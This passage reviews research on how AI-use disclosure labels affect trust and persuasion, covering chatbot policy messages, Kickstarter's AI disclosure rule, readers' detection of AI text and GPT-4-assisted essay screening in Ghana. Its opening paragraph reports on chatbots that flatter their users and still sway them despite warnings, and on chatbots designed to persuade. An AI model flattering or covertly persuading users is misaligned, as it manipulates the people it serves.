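Research on chatbots has found the same gap between trust and influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot conversation raised support for a policy by 13.1 points with an AI label and 12.6 without one, and the researchers ruled out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points. Disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade did reduce its effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a plain AI label changed neither users' trust in a chatbot nor its influence on them. Explicit warnings that the chatbot tended to flatter its users lowered their trust but did little to reduce its influence.

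An AI label can even make people more receptive. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes experiments by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek in which people read arguments against their own position. They were more open to the arguments if they thought AI had written them, because they saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. A petition in a resident's name can't benefit much from this, since readers know the resident wants something.

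### Why the email label did more harm

The strength of the evidence in the messages can't easily explain the whole difference. GPT-4o's policy messages cited statistics and experts, which readers might accept from any source, but in the email experiment the label's negative effect was about the same whether or not the advice came with evidence.

A more likely reason is that the email label reflected on a person. Readers could think that a colleague who used ChatGPT was lazy or didn't really know the subject, whereas the policy messages had no human author to blame. The policy label also described the AI as an expert, which is more flattering than a note that someone used ChatGPT. In both respects, the email study is closer to AI writing assistance, but it is only one experiment with 232 people.

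The wording of the label may matter too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a paper on news writing, reports that readers trusted headlines labelled "AI-generated" less, apparently because they assumed no one had supervised the AI. A resident who adds "I used AI to correct my English" gives readers less reason to assume that.

### Labels where money is at stake

In August 2023, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to explain how their projects used AI. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) compared projects that involved AI with other projects before and after the change. They estimate that the rule reduced the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%.

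These losses are large, but they are only indirect evidence about writing, because a project might use AI to make the product itself. Someone who wants a hand-drawn board game has a good reason to avoid AI illustrations, even if the project's pitch is persuasive.

The researchers also identified AI projects by keyword. Before the rule, creators had little reason to mention AI unless they expected it to attract backers. Afterwards, creators who would have left it out had to mention it. The AI projects identified before and after the rule may therefore have differed in more than disclosure, which could explain part of the drop.

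In four online experiments, Wang and Liang changed the wording of real Kickstarter disclosures. People were more willing to pledge money when the disclosure was detailed and seemed authentic, and less willing when it described heavier use of AI or was overly enthusiastic. The enthusiasm made them suspect that the creator was misrepresenting the role of AI. If the same holds for letters and petitions, a plain account of what the AI did should reduce support less than a vague or overly enthusiastic one.

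### Readers who guess

Most AI-assisted text has no label, and writers may be slow to add one. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that readers are more likely than writers to think disclosure is necessary. When writers had used AI with little intention of their own, readers saw more need for disclosure, while writers saw less.

When text isn't labelled as AI-assisted, the penalty depends on whether readers can tell. Abbas Nejad and colleagues tested recruiters in November 2024 and found that they could tell no better than chance. But *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), which collected 1,790 judgements of 300 articles, found that people who often write with AI tools recognise AI text accurately. People who rarely or never use them were poor judges and too confident in their answers.

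People have read much more AI text since 2023, so more of them can probably recognise it now, though models and the ways people disguise their output have also changed. Results from 2023 for readers who weren't told about AI use may therefore overstate how persuasive the same text would be today.

Readers can recognise AI text without disliking it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, most of the drop in ratings for AI-drafted essays came from raters who were unfamiliar with ChatGPT, and Nakano and colleagues found that readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use. The readers most likely to object may therefore be the least able to spot it. But raters familiar with ChatGPT were the ones who marked down stories that it had only edited.

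#### Screening applications in Ghana

*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) examines how screeners in a recruitment round in Ghana treated AI text when nobody had told them which applications contained it. The study covers 697 applications for a fellowship that places graduates as teachers in poor rural schools. Applicants answered six essay questions in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Detection software classified 45% of the answers as AI-written, and about 60% of applicants had submitted at least one such answer.

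Human screeners and GPT-4 both graded every answer from 1 to 5 against the same criteria, which didn't mention AI use. The screeners graded AI-written answers about 10% higher than other answers, while GPT-4 graded them about 13% higher. Awuah and colleagues describe the screeners' smaller margin in favor of AI-written answers as a discount.

That lead shrank by about half as the screeners read more applications. The researchers think the screeners learned to recognise AI writing and began to hold it against applicants as a sign of low effort or dishonesty. However, AI-written answers were 55% less likely to contain specific information, such as the applicant's university, so the screeners might have tired of generic answers without thinking about AI.

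GPT-4 is also a questionable benchmark. Awuah and colleagues treat its grades as unbiased because it followed the criteria, but a language model may give higher grades to prose that resembles its own. If so, part of the "discount" would come from GPT-4's inflated grades.

Some screeners saw GPT-4's grade before settling on their own. They overruled it 8 percentage points more often for AI-written answers than for others, and this may have affected who got the job. The table shows the approximate share of applicants who received an offer, according to who decided which of them went on to an interview:

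| Who graded the essays | Application entirely AI-written | Other applications |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners alone | 20% | 21% |
| Screeners who saw GPT-4's grades | 16% | 29% |
| GPT-4 alone | 43% | 37% |

Different staff assessed the applicants in person, without using the essay grades. The bottom row therefore suggests that people who relied on AI were no worse candidates, and that screeners who overruled GPT-4 may have rejected some good ones. The numbers are small, since only 220 applications were entirely AI-written. When screeners worked alone, as they usually would, applicants' use of AI made almost no difference to their chance of an offer.

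### Distrust of all polished text

Suspicion of AI use can also hurt people who write without AI help. Corpus and colleagues raised this possibility for Change.org. On Freelancer.com, employers came to value tailored letters less, even when workers hadn't used the site's AI tool.

An experiment from before ChatGPT suggests that suspicion does the most harm when readers think only some writers use AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes the experiment, in which participants read identical Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Believing that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) argues that Amazon is such a mixed setting, because buyers can suspect any book and have no way to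 check.

If this holds more widely, the penalty could shrink as AI help becomes normal, because using it would no longer set a writer apart. The essay experiment gives some reason to doubt that. Each rater in the disclosure group read six pieces produced the same way, and those who read only AI-drafted pieces still gave lower ratings. But they were judging quality, not trust, and they may have assumed that other writers had worked without AI.

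*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites research showing that when only some items carry a warning, people find the rest more credible, even after learning how the labelling works. A resident who admits to using AI could therefore make a neighbour's unlabelled petition look more trustworthy, even if AI wrote it.
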